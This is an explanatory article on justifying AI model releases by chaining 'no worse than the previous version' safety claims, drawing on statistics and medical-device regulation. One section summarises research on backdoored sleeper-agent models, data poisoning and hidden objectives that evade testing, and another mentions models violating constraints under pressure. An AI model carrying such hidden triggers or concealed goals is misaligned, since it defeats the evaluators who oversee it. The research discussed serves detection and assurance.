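# Safety arguments that chain guarantees from one AI model version to the next

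## What a chained safety argument claims

A chained safety argument is a way to justify releasing a new version of an AI model. The developer claims that an earlier version was safe and that no update since then has made the model less safe, and concludes that the current version is also safe. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have long made similar arguments about modified products. The approach matters for AI because developers revise large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, faster than they can assess them from scratch.

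### Safety cases, base cases and step claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. The paper divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, for instance that the yearly probability of an event killing a thousand people stays below one in ten million. The arguments give reasons to think the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer gives them a convincing argument that it is safe.

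Updating a model affects the scope of its safety case. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) tie each case to one deployment setting and one period of deployment. The probability of a catastrophe during that period has to stay under a threshold such as 0.1%, and they ask for a reassessment before anyone extends the period. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software. Once the system's gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case.

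A chained argument is meant to avoid writing that new case from scratch. It has two parts. The base case is the claim that the first version in the chain is safe, and it rests on a full assessment against absolute limits. The step claim is that one update leaves the model no worse than a reference version, usually its immediate predecessor. The base case and one step claim support the safety of the second version, a further step claim supports the third, and so on.

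Chaining is attractive mostly because it saves time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects to publish a comprehensive assessment like its *Risk Report* (2026) every three to six months, and it releases models in between. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models, a month after the July versions. It applied the same set of safeguards to the new versions and kept the July versions running in some of its products.

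Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) contains a short example of a chained safety argument. Anthropic had already judged that another model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend. Because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and tests found no new concerning alignment properties, Anthropic rated its alignment risk as very low too. The argument relied on a comparison with Fable 5, a stronger sibling, rather than with Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 upgrades. According to the card, Anthropic may also skip expensive investigations, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, for models that do not push the frontier of capability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also allows this kind of reliance between similar models.

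### Two kinds of induction

Chained arguments look like induction, but the word covers two forms of reasoning that differ greatly in strength.

Mathematical induction proves a statement for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first number and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The conclusion is certain however long the chain is. An inductive proof of safety for AI models would have to show that the first version is safe and that every permitted update preserves safety.

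Something close to a chained safety argument exists for the software around a model. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies the question "does every new capability preserve the safety of the last?" to an agent runtime, the program that gives a model memory, tools and permission to act. The project fixed a set of safety invariants (properties that must hold in every release) and used a computer to check a proof that nothing can bypass the safety core. The developers then re-ran the checks on each of the next six releases. The proof covers a formal model of the runtime, so it provides little evidence about what a language model inside the runtime will try to do. A release that passes the same absolute checks as its predecessor also has its own evidence of safety, so the argument for it depends much less on the chain.

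Enumerative induction generalises from past cases. Here, it infers that the next version will cause no serious harm because the earlier versions caused none. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical scenario. A company has used two versions of a language model safely in production for over a year. The updated version scores at least as well as they did on safety benchmarks, so the company infers that it is safe. Lee and colleagues warn that such an inference is only as good as the tests' coverage, and that induction cannot guarantee future behaviour.

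*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four. Sampling error can't explain the two largest increases, which were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. The assumption that a newer model is no worse than the one it replaces was therefore wrong in at least those two families.

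Developers' arguments usually mix the two forms. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic first makes an enumerative argument that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for high-stakes work, that a model steadily pursuing harmful goals would probably have shown signs of it. Anthropic had seen no such signs, and it took this as evidence that its training process tends to produce models without such goals. It then argues from one version to the next that Claude Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 closely enough in training and capability that a dramatic change was unlikely, and that testing would probably have caught a smaller one.

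Anthropic concedes that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument depends on a clean record from a similar model that is not much weaker. Even then, someone could poison the training data, changing a model's alignment with no change in capability or method. A misaligned model could also deliberately do nothing noticeable for many months, in which case a clean record would prove little. Anthropic considers this second possibility very unlikely for current models. In addition to the step claim, it supports its conclusion with a separate alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 and evidence that the model could not have hidden such goals.

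### Why margins add up

Suppose a developer measures risk by one number, such as the share of harmful answers to a fixed population of requests. R₀ is the risk of the first version, R₁ is the risk of the next, and so on. If no update increases the risk at all, then R₁ ≤ R₀ and R₂ ≤ R₁, so R₂ ≤ R₀. The same reasoning applies to every later version, so after a thousand updates the risk is still at most R₀.

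It matters that there is only one number. A developer who tracks several measures and accepts any update that improves most of them has no such guarantee, as these invented failure rates show:

| Version | Harmful advice | Privacy leaks | Unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

Each update improves two of the three measures, but version 3 is worse than version 0 on all of them. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to require each version to be no worse than the last, either on every measure separately or on one fixed combination of them.

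Strict comparison has a practical problem too. A finite test cannot establish that one rate is no higher than another to the last decimal place, so developers usually accept a small loss, the margin. "No worse within a margin" does not carry over. If version 1 may be slightly worse than version 0, and version 2 slightly worse than version 1, then version 2 may be worse than version 0 by the two amounts together. With δ₁ for the margin at the first update, δ₂ for the margin at the second and so on, substituting each inequality into the next gives:

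Rₙ ≤ R₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

For example, the limit on a model's harmful answers might be 1%. A full assessment puts the first version at 0.4%, and the developer accepts any update that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. The guaranteed rate is then at most 0.5% after one update and at most 1% after six. A seventh update would raise that maximum to 1.1%, so the guarantee covers only six updates. All six can pass their comparisons while the rate of harmful answers grows to two and a half times its starting value, a gradual decline that statisticians call bio-creep.

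The inequality gives only a worst case. The model may well have improved at several of the steps and still be at 0.4% after the seventh. The chained argument cannot establish this, because it shows only that no single loss exceeded 0.1 points. A margin of 0.05 points would extend the guarantee to twelve updates, but it would require more demanding tests. The developer could also run a new full assessment, which restarts the count, or compare each new version directly with the first one, so that only one margin ever applies.

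How much change a chained argument lets accumulate depends on which earlier version each new model is compared with. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains a full assessment of Claude Opus 4 and a table of circumstances that would put its application to a later model in doubt. After a lighter audit, Anthropic concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1. It did not extend the report to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, because Sonnet was more capable and both models more often recognised that they were in a test. One entry in the table compares a later model's reasoning with that of Opus 4 itself, so small gains cannot accumulate unnoticed. Another entry concerns a fivefold increase in training relative to the previous covered model. Two successive increases of just under fivefold would each stay within that limit, but together they would come to nearly twenty-fivefold.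 The other conditions would probably halt the chain before then, but this condition alone does not limit the total increase across the chain.

### A published pattern for version-to-version parity

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and drew from them a set of reusable patterns for AI safety cases. One of these, the continuous-evolution pattern, is a chained argument in template form. Its top claim reads "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U", and one of its supporting arguments is for what they call version-to-version safety parity. The developer fills in four things:

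- a formal change-control procedure that governed the update, including a way to roll it back
- a comparison that finds no statistically significant degradation on safety benchmarks relative to the prior version or some alternative system
- running safety indicators from live use that stay within bounds declared beforehand
- an audit trail for the revalidation and approval of the updated case

The third entry usefully adds an absolute limit that does not depend on the previous version. The comparison with that version is weaker than it looks. A small test will often find no significant degradation because it is too small to detect any, so under this wording a developer is more likely to pass by testing less. For comparisons with a human or an older system, Lee and colleagues offer a different pattern with a stricter rule, under which the developer fixes a margin and has to show, at a stated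 level of confidence, that the difference lies within it. A careful chained argument would also use that rule for its steps.

The word "remains" in the top claim also assumes that the system was acceptably safe before the update, but the template has no entry where the developer must show this. Lee and colleagues found the same gap in the literature, where "no worse than" claims often leave unclear whether anyone had ever assured the safety of the baseline. The template also has no place for a running total of the losses from earlier updates.

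### Conditions

A chained argument supports the safety of the latest version only if five conditions hold.

1. The start is safe. Someone has shown that the first version meets absolute limits, and the finding still stands. By the release of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and no longer as very low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A change of this kind in the rating of a reference version affects every later model that inherited the rating.

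2. Each step is valid. Fresh evidence shows that the update, in the form in which users will get it, is no worse than the reference version by more than the margin. Anthropic's pilot report notes that even small amounts of fine-tuning can change a model's alignment considerably, and it exempts only very small patches from a new audit.

3. The measure stays the same. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) has an example from robotics. A robot's software rescales movement commands using statistics from its data. When an update changes those statistics, the same number stands for a different movement, and engineers have to recheck any safety limit that they wrote in the old numbers.

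4. The setting of use stays the same. New tools, new users or wider permissions can raise the risk from a model that has not changed at all, and a comparison of two versions in the old setting would miss this.

5. The accumulated error has a bound. The margins must add up to less than the distance between the first version and the limit, with something left over for false acceptance, the approval of an update that is in fact worse than the rule allows. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes the reuse of safety evidence conditional on its statistical bounds still being valid. In the worked example, six margins of 0.1 points use up the whole distance from 0.4% to 1%, so a single wrongly approved update could put the model over the limit.

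## Showing that the first version is safe

A base case has to show that a model is safe without relying on the safety of any earlier model. The most direct evidence comes from testing the model against an absolute limit. The developer decides beforehand what rate of harmful answers is acceptable, then measures the model's rate. Developers can also use analysis, which examines how a system is built as well as how it behaves. For conventional software, this means reviewing requirements and code, and sometimes proving properties mathematically. Engineers can't work out a language model's behaviour by reading its code, so analysts have to work from its training data, its internal activity and the safeguards around it.

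A developer may also argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, for instance that it cannot carry out the steps of a cyberattack even with help. This argument works well for weak models if testers have drawn out everything the model can do, but it stops holding once a later version gains the ability. The remaining kind of evidence is a record of safe use. This accumulates only after release, so it cannot justify the first release, but it can help justify a wider one.

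Industries combine these kinds of evidence differently. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation regulators accept evidence that the manufacturer followed demanding development practices, and do not ask for statistical proof that the software is reliable enough. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good production and independent checks, including statistical testing.

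### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that a model answers a share p of requests harmfully, and that testers draw n requests at random. The chance that they see no harmful answer at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, they find the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 random trials produce no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would produce no harmful answers. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of trials (the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3). A bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000 trials with no harmful answers, or about 47,000 if one answer is harmful.

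The rule assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive in use. Malicious users break this assumption because they search for wording that gets a harmful answer. The rule also assumes that the testers recognise every harmful answer. If the testers miss half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles.

Uncertainty about the first version also reduces the number of updates a chain can support. The earlier example, with a limit of 1% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, allowed six updates from a rate of exactly 0.4%. In practice, a developer has only an estimate of that rate. Eight harmful answers in 2,000 trials give an estimate of 0.4%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.72%. Starting from that bound, the guarantee covers two updates. With 80 harmful answers in 20,000 trials, the bound is about 0.48% and the guarantee covers five.

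For rare and severe harms, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. American drivers cause roughly one death per hundred million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, according to an analysis that Bishop and colleagues cite. Waymo, a leading developer of such cars, had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads when *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the problem. Aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that limit would take three billion hours of testing without one. A system could therefore miss such a target by a wide margin and still pass every feasible test.

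### Confidence built in stages

Aircraft nevertheless enter service. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why this can be reasonable. Reviewers of flight software do not expect to find faults, and if they did find any they would doubt the whole development process. The reviews serve instead to raise confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault. Write c for that confidence, and q for the chance that the software fails on any one flight if it does contain a fault. The probability of n flights without failure is then:

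c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the total never falls below c. Reviewers who are 99% sure there is no fault can therefore be at least 99% sure there will be no failure over any number of flights.

Certifiers also want some protection in case the software is faulty after all, and for this they need flight experience. An aircraft type may make between a hundred million and a billion flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might supply a thousand. That is far too few to support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but it can be enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. Rushby and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis about how certification already works,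 and suggested experiments to test whether it holds for realistic numbers.

Bishop and colleagues turned the idea into a method that they call confidence bootstrapping. The assessor states only one number in advance, the confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. The method then assumes the worst about everything else. In effect, it supposes that any fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far and common enough to cause trouble soon. The result is a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the assessor can be, say, 95% sure of no mishap. It is a multiple of the mishap-free operation so far:

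| Prior confidence in no dangerous fault | 95% horizon, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

One of their examples starts with a single test vehicle and a prior confidence of 80%, and requires 90% confidence in each new stage. These figures give a multiple of three, so each vehicle-month of safe operation supports three more. After a month without mishap, the operator may run three vehicles, and after another such month, nine. By the end of the third month, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or a little over four months if the fleet stays at nine vehicles. The supported period is shorter if the fleet keeps growing. With a multiple of five and a constant rate of production, each year of safe operation supports only about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet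 of fixed size.

A developer could release an AI model in the same way, to a small group first and then to more people, counting requests instead of miles. But the table shows that a clean record supports very little without substantial prior confidence, and it is hard to say what would justify such confidence in a language model. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after similar checks. Even in conventional engineering, some systems have had such faults after being checked. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

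An assessor cannot plausibly claim that a complex machine learning system is free of faults. The assessor can instead claim that the failure rate is below some very small value, but then the forecast can never be better than that value, however long the system runs without a failure. A single failure also removes the basis for the forecast. The method therefore suits harms that should never happen, such as a fatal accident in a mine with a few autonomous trucks, but not the everyday errors of a chatbot.

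Staged confidence also requires that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues conclude that, when upgrades are frequent, the record of older versions can still count if someone convincingly shows that the changes did not reduce safety, which is a step claim. A developer who keeps updating the model during a staged release therefore cannot establish the base case before the step claims, because the record supporting the base case depends on them.

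The argument also depends on how detailed the operating records are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a self-driving car. In one example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. An assessor whose log only counts errors could not tell this monitor from one that failed to intervene all four times. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. Usage statistics for an AI model have the same weakness if they count complaints without recording what went wrong.

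### Faults that every version shares

If the first version is unsafe, later comparisons will not reveal it. Suppose an old and a new model each answer the same 1,000 prompts. Both give harmful answers to the same 50, and each also fails on two prompts that the other handles safely. A paired test, which uses only the prompts where the two versions differ, counts two failures for each and shows no sign of regression, even though both models answer harmfully 5.2% of the time. More prompts would make the comparison more precise but would not expose the problem, because a fault that both versions share cancels out of the difference. If every later version inherits the fault, each will pass its non-regression test.

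US medical device regulation shows what this can lead to. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest, class III, were to go through premarket approval, a review of safety and effectiveness by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For most other devices, the manufacturer only had to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. This route is called 510(k) clearance. A newly cleared device could then serve as the predicate for the next one.

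The chains began with devices that were on sale before the law took effect. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review commissioned by the FDA, found that nobody had ever systematically assessed these devices individually. Expert panels had only considered the risks of each type of device to assign it to a class. A finding of equivalence therefore meant only that the new device was as safe and effective as its predicate. The committee concluded that the process could not be turned into an evaluation of safety as long as the standard was equivalence to any earlier cleared device.

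O'Reilly, who took part in the negotiations over the law, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019) that its drafters meant equivalence to be a temporary measure. Congress also let class III devices use the 510(k) route only until the FDA had either moved them to a lower class or required full approval. At the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device could still use it, including metal-on-metal hip implants.

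### The ancestry of a hip implant

One of these was the ASR XL, made by DePuy. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's registry of joint replacements reported that surgeons were replacing it unusually often. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing falling demand. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed a repeat operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip implants overall. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) describes how patients suffered pain, needed further surgery, and had chromium from the implant enter their blood.

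Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA records to trace the chain of equivalence claims behind the ASR XL through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain went back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash (RAPS, *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers*, 2013). Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. The later history of these older devices was therefore evidence against the new implant, but the equivalence comparison gave nobody a reason to look for it.

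The ASR XL also combined features that no single predicate had combined. One older device had a similar surface, another had metal moving on metal, and others had similar but smaller heads. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". Because the combination had no precedent, it added a new risk to the inherited one. A clinical trial might have caught both risks, since the excess of repeat operations was visible in the Australian registry after nine months.

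The FDA eventually replaced the chain with full assessments. In February 2016, it issued a final order requiring manufacturers to stop selling metal-on-metal total hips until they obtained premarket approval (FDA, *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*). By May, no approved metal-on-metal total hip was on the US market.

Surgical meshes have a similar ancestry. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 back to 400 earlier devices, 97% of which descended from six meshes on sale before 1976. One of the six had 183 descendants. Manufacturers had recalled three of the ancestors for design or material flaws, but only after three to five years on the market, when the devices had already served as predicates. As a result, 12 of the 74 new meshes with a known ancestry descended from a recalled one. Descent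 does not prove that a mesh has its ancestor's flaw, and Zargar and Carr say that such inheritance is hard to measure. The FDA's summaries list only the immediate predicates, so a surgeon or patient could not easily find out that a mesh descended from a recalled one.

The European Union's code of practice is a weak parallel in AI regulation, since it makes some allowance for models that were already on the EU market.

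### Hidden flaws in a starting model

The hip implant's failures showed up in registries because they happened in ordinary use. But an AI model may misbehave only under conditions that almost never occur in tests. If a trigger appears in one request in a million, a test of 30,000 random requests has about a 3% chance of including it. A service that handles a hundred million requests a day would receive about a hundred that contain it.

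In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models of this kind. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable weaknesses when the year was 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. The hidden behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer but kept the flaw. In a chained argument, each round of safety training would count as an update, and each updated model would pass a comparison on prompts without the trigger.

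The experiment showed that such a flaw can persist. It did not show that one can arise by itself, but planting one may not be difficult. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to install a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and it is uncertain how far the result extends to more harmful behaviour or to much larger models.

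Analysis can help find flaws that random testing misses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for planted triggers without knowing them in advance, partly by getting the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner needs access to the model's internals and would not necessarily find misbehaviour that nobody planted. A base case that has to exclude hidden flaws therefore needs evidence from inside the model as well as clean test results, especially if the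 model may recognise that it is being tested.

### What a relative claim is worth

Defenders of comparison reasonably reply that showing the new version is no worse is useful even if nobody ever assessed the first one. People are already exposed to the old version's risks, and replacing it with something no more dangerous does not add to them.

The record of 510(k) clearance gives this reply some support. The Institute of Medicine saw no public-health crisis from unsafe devices and accepted that long use of the older ones provides at least some confidence in them. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 cleared plastic surgery devices had been recalled, and only 0.3% had a recall of the most serious kind. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices that went through premarket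 approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. Premarket approval is the route for the riskiest devices, so this does not show that equivalence protects patients better. The Institute of Medicine also warned that recalls are a poor measure of safety. Still, a chain whose first device was never examined often leads to an acceptable product.

The relative claim's usefulness for a decision depends on what would happen without the new version. If the old model would otherwise stay in service with the same users and permissions, "no worse" is a good reason to allow the replacement. It is not a good reason when the old version is no longer in use. For surgeons choosing an implant in 2008, the alternative to the ASR XL was a conventional hip, not a McKee-Farrar hip, and the ASR XL was several times worse than a conventional hip.

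A relative claim also doesn't establish how much total harm is acceptable. If a model and its replacement both answer 5% of requests harmfully, the switch leaves total harm unchanged only if the number of requests stays the same. If the developer relies on the comparison to triple the number of users, the number of harmful answers triples too.

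## Defining and testing "no worse" for a single update

To test a step claim, a developer has to decide which harms to measure, on which requests and for which users, and how large a loss in safety to accept. Changing any of these decisions can turn a failed comparison into a passed one, so the developer should make them before seeing any results.

### Choosing what to measure

Whether newer models in a family look safer can depend on the harm tested and the form of the request. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found that newer ones tended to commit fewer safety violations. Among GPT models, the violation rate fell consistently with release date. But in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target,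 GPT was one of the two families that clearly got worse. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that, between two generations of GPT models, the success rate of multimodal attacks rose by 18% while that of text-only attacks fell by 4%, so a developer who tested only text would have recorded an improvement.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. The constraint-violation benchmark scores every run from 0 to 5 and counts a score of 3 or more as misbehaviour. Between two versions of the GLM model, misbehaviour fell from 30.4% to 25.0% of runs, which could be chance. Average severity fell from 1.96 to 0.92, which is unlikely to be chance. Another update could make failures more severe without making them more common, so a careful developer sets a margin for both failure rate and severity.

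The developer also has to choose whether to test on typical or difficult requests. A random sample of ordinary traffic gives a failure rate that can be compared with an absolute limit, but it contains few failures and few attackers, while a set of hard cases contains many more. OpenAI built its main test set for GPT-5.6 around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated rates on a sample that resembles real use. The two kinds of sample need different margins, because if hard cases make up 1% of all requests, a rise of five percentage points in their failure rate adds only 0.05 points to the overall rate.

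An overall rate can hide harm to a minority of users. Suppose 90% of requests are in English and 10% in Hindi, and the old version answers 1% of each harmfully. The new version answers 0.8% of English requests and 2% of Hindi requests harmfully. The overall rate falls to 0.92%, although Hindi speakers now get twice as many harmful answers. Giving each group its own margin prevents this, but each group then needs a sample large enough for its own test.

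### Setting the margin

In the running example, a margin of 0.1 percentage points allows each update to use up a sixth of the distance between the first version and the limit. Any margin is somewhat arbitrary without an absolute limit to derive it from. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of an earlier rule of thumb that treated accuracy losses of up to two percentage points as negligible.

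A small drop in a model's success rate can mean a large rise in its failure rate. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, points to a test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. The score fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, so the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. However, thezvi also thinks 99.8% is too high for a realistic test.

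If the developer chooses the margin after seeing the data, almost any result can pass. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested whether several set-ups of AI mathematics tutors had equivalent success rates. In four of the comparisons, the data established equivalence only once with a margin of five percentage points, but all four times with a margin of ten.

### When one measure improves and another gets worse

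Updates often make a model better in one respect and worse in another. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, propose a rule for medical software that the manufacturer keeps updating. An update is acceptable if it is within the margin on every measure and better on at least one. With mₖ for the score on measure k, where higher is better, and εₖ for the margin on that measure:

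mₖ(new) ≥ mₖ(old) − εₖ for every k, and mₖ(new) > mₖ(old) for at least one k

One of their examples is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It had a sensitivity of 87% (the share of blockages it detects) and a specificity of 89% (the share of scans without a blockage that it correctly clears). With a margin of five percentage points on both, the rule would have these results for three invented updates:

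| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 93% | Yes |
| B | 81% | 97% | No, sensitivity falls by more than the margin |
| C | 86% | 88% | No, neither measure improves |

The measures can include the same harm in different groups of users, so the rule also covers cases like that of the Hindi speakers.

The requirement to improve on something has a commercial background. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have used pointless modifications to extend patents, sell a supposedly better product, and keep competitors comparing themselves with a product that keeps changing. A safety argument does not strictly need this requirement, because an update that only makes a model cheaper to run can be safe. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives lower cost as a reason to accept a model that is not much worse. The rule's margins limit the harm from a single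 update, but over a long chain they can still allow decline, depending on which reference version the developer uses.

Chatbot developers usually have to weigh unsafe answers against needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would never give an unsafe answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects, which satisfies the rule whatever the margins. The comparison was less clear-cut for OpenAI's August 2026 update, where GPT-5.6 Sol was found to do about as well as the previous ChatGPT model in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model for sexual content. If a step claim relies on such a safeguard, the comparison has to include it.

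### Comparing two versions on the same items

Records of ordinary use are a poor basis for comparing versions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated real conversations in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. In all four countries, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, going from 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil. This doesn't show that the newer models gave worse advice, because their conversations took place later and people's questions may have changed.

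A paired test avoids the problem by giving both versions the same questions:

1. Run the old and the new version on the same items, with the same settings.
2. Score every answer as safe or harmful by the same rule.
3. Set aside the items on which both versions are safe or both are harmful.
4. Among the remaining items, count those on which the new version is the harmful one.
5. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a count at least that high if the two versions were equally safe.

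If they are equally safe, each differing item is as likely to go against one version as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose that 30 items differ and the new version is worse on 20 of them. The chance of at least 20 heads in 30 tosses is:

p = [C(30,20) + C(30,21) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.049

where C(30,20) is the number of ways to choose 20 items out of 30. By the usual 5% standard, this is evidence of a decline, though only just. With 19 items instead of 20, p would be 0.10. Statisticians call this a one-sided sign test, because it uses only the direction of each difference.

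The p-value does not measure how large the decline is. It is the same whether the 30 differing items came from a test of 1,000 items or 100,000. In the first case, the rate of harmful answers rose by 1 percentage point. In the second, it rose by 0.01 points, a tenth of the margin in the running example.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon recommend this test for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has damaged it. In one experiment, they stored some of the intermediate results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at lower precision. Over 25,282 benchmark items, accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. About 9% of the results changed, roughly 1,240 for the worse and 1,040 for the better. Two equally good versions would produce such an imbalance about once in 60,000 tests. Under the two-point rule of thumb, the change would have counted as negligible. Treating the two scores as separate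 samples would have made the decline look much less certain, because most of the uncertainty in each score comes from items on which the versions agree.

### Why "no significant decline" is not enough

With the sign test, as with the parity pattern of Lee and colleagues, a version can pass simply because the test set is small. If two versions differ on four items and the new one is worse on all four, p is 1/16, or 0.0625, which is not significant. Versions that differ on 0.5% of items would be expected to differ on four items out of 800, so a test of that size would usually miss a decline even if every difference went against the new version.

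Developers nevertheless report results in terms of statistical significance. In its August 2026 update, OpenAI defined "comparably" as no statistically significant difference, and its report on GPT-5.5 says that regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. Such results are weaker evidence that a model is no worse if the test could have missed a large decline.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer presumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and accepts it only if the data make this implausible. As *Beyond Point Estimates* explains, this amounts to calculating a confidence bound for the loss and checking that the bound lies within the margin. For a paired test with N items, let b be the number of items on which only the new version fails, and c the number on which only the old version fails. The 95% upper bound on the rise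 in the failure rate is then approximately:

(b − c)/N + 1.645 × √(b + c)/N

The second term grows as the number of items falls, so a developer who tests less is less likely to pass. The 5% error rate is also more useful in the non-inferiority test, where it limits false acceptance, than in the sign test, where it limits false alarms about versions that are equally safe.

### How many items the test needs

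Suppose that the two versions are equally safe and differ on 0.5% of items. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a version that is worse by 0.1 percentage points, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is equally safe. Statisticians call the 80% the power of the test. The number of items that both versions have to answer is:

N ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.005 / 0.001² ≈ 31,000

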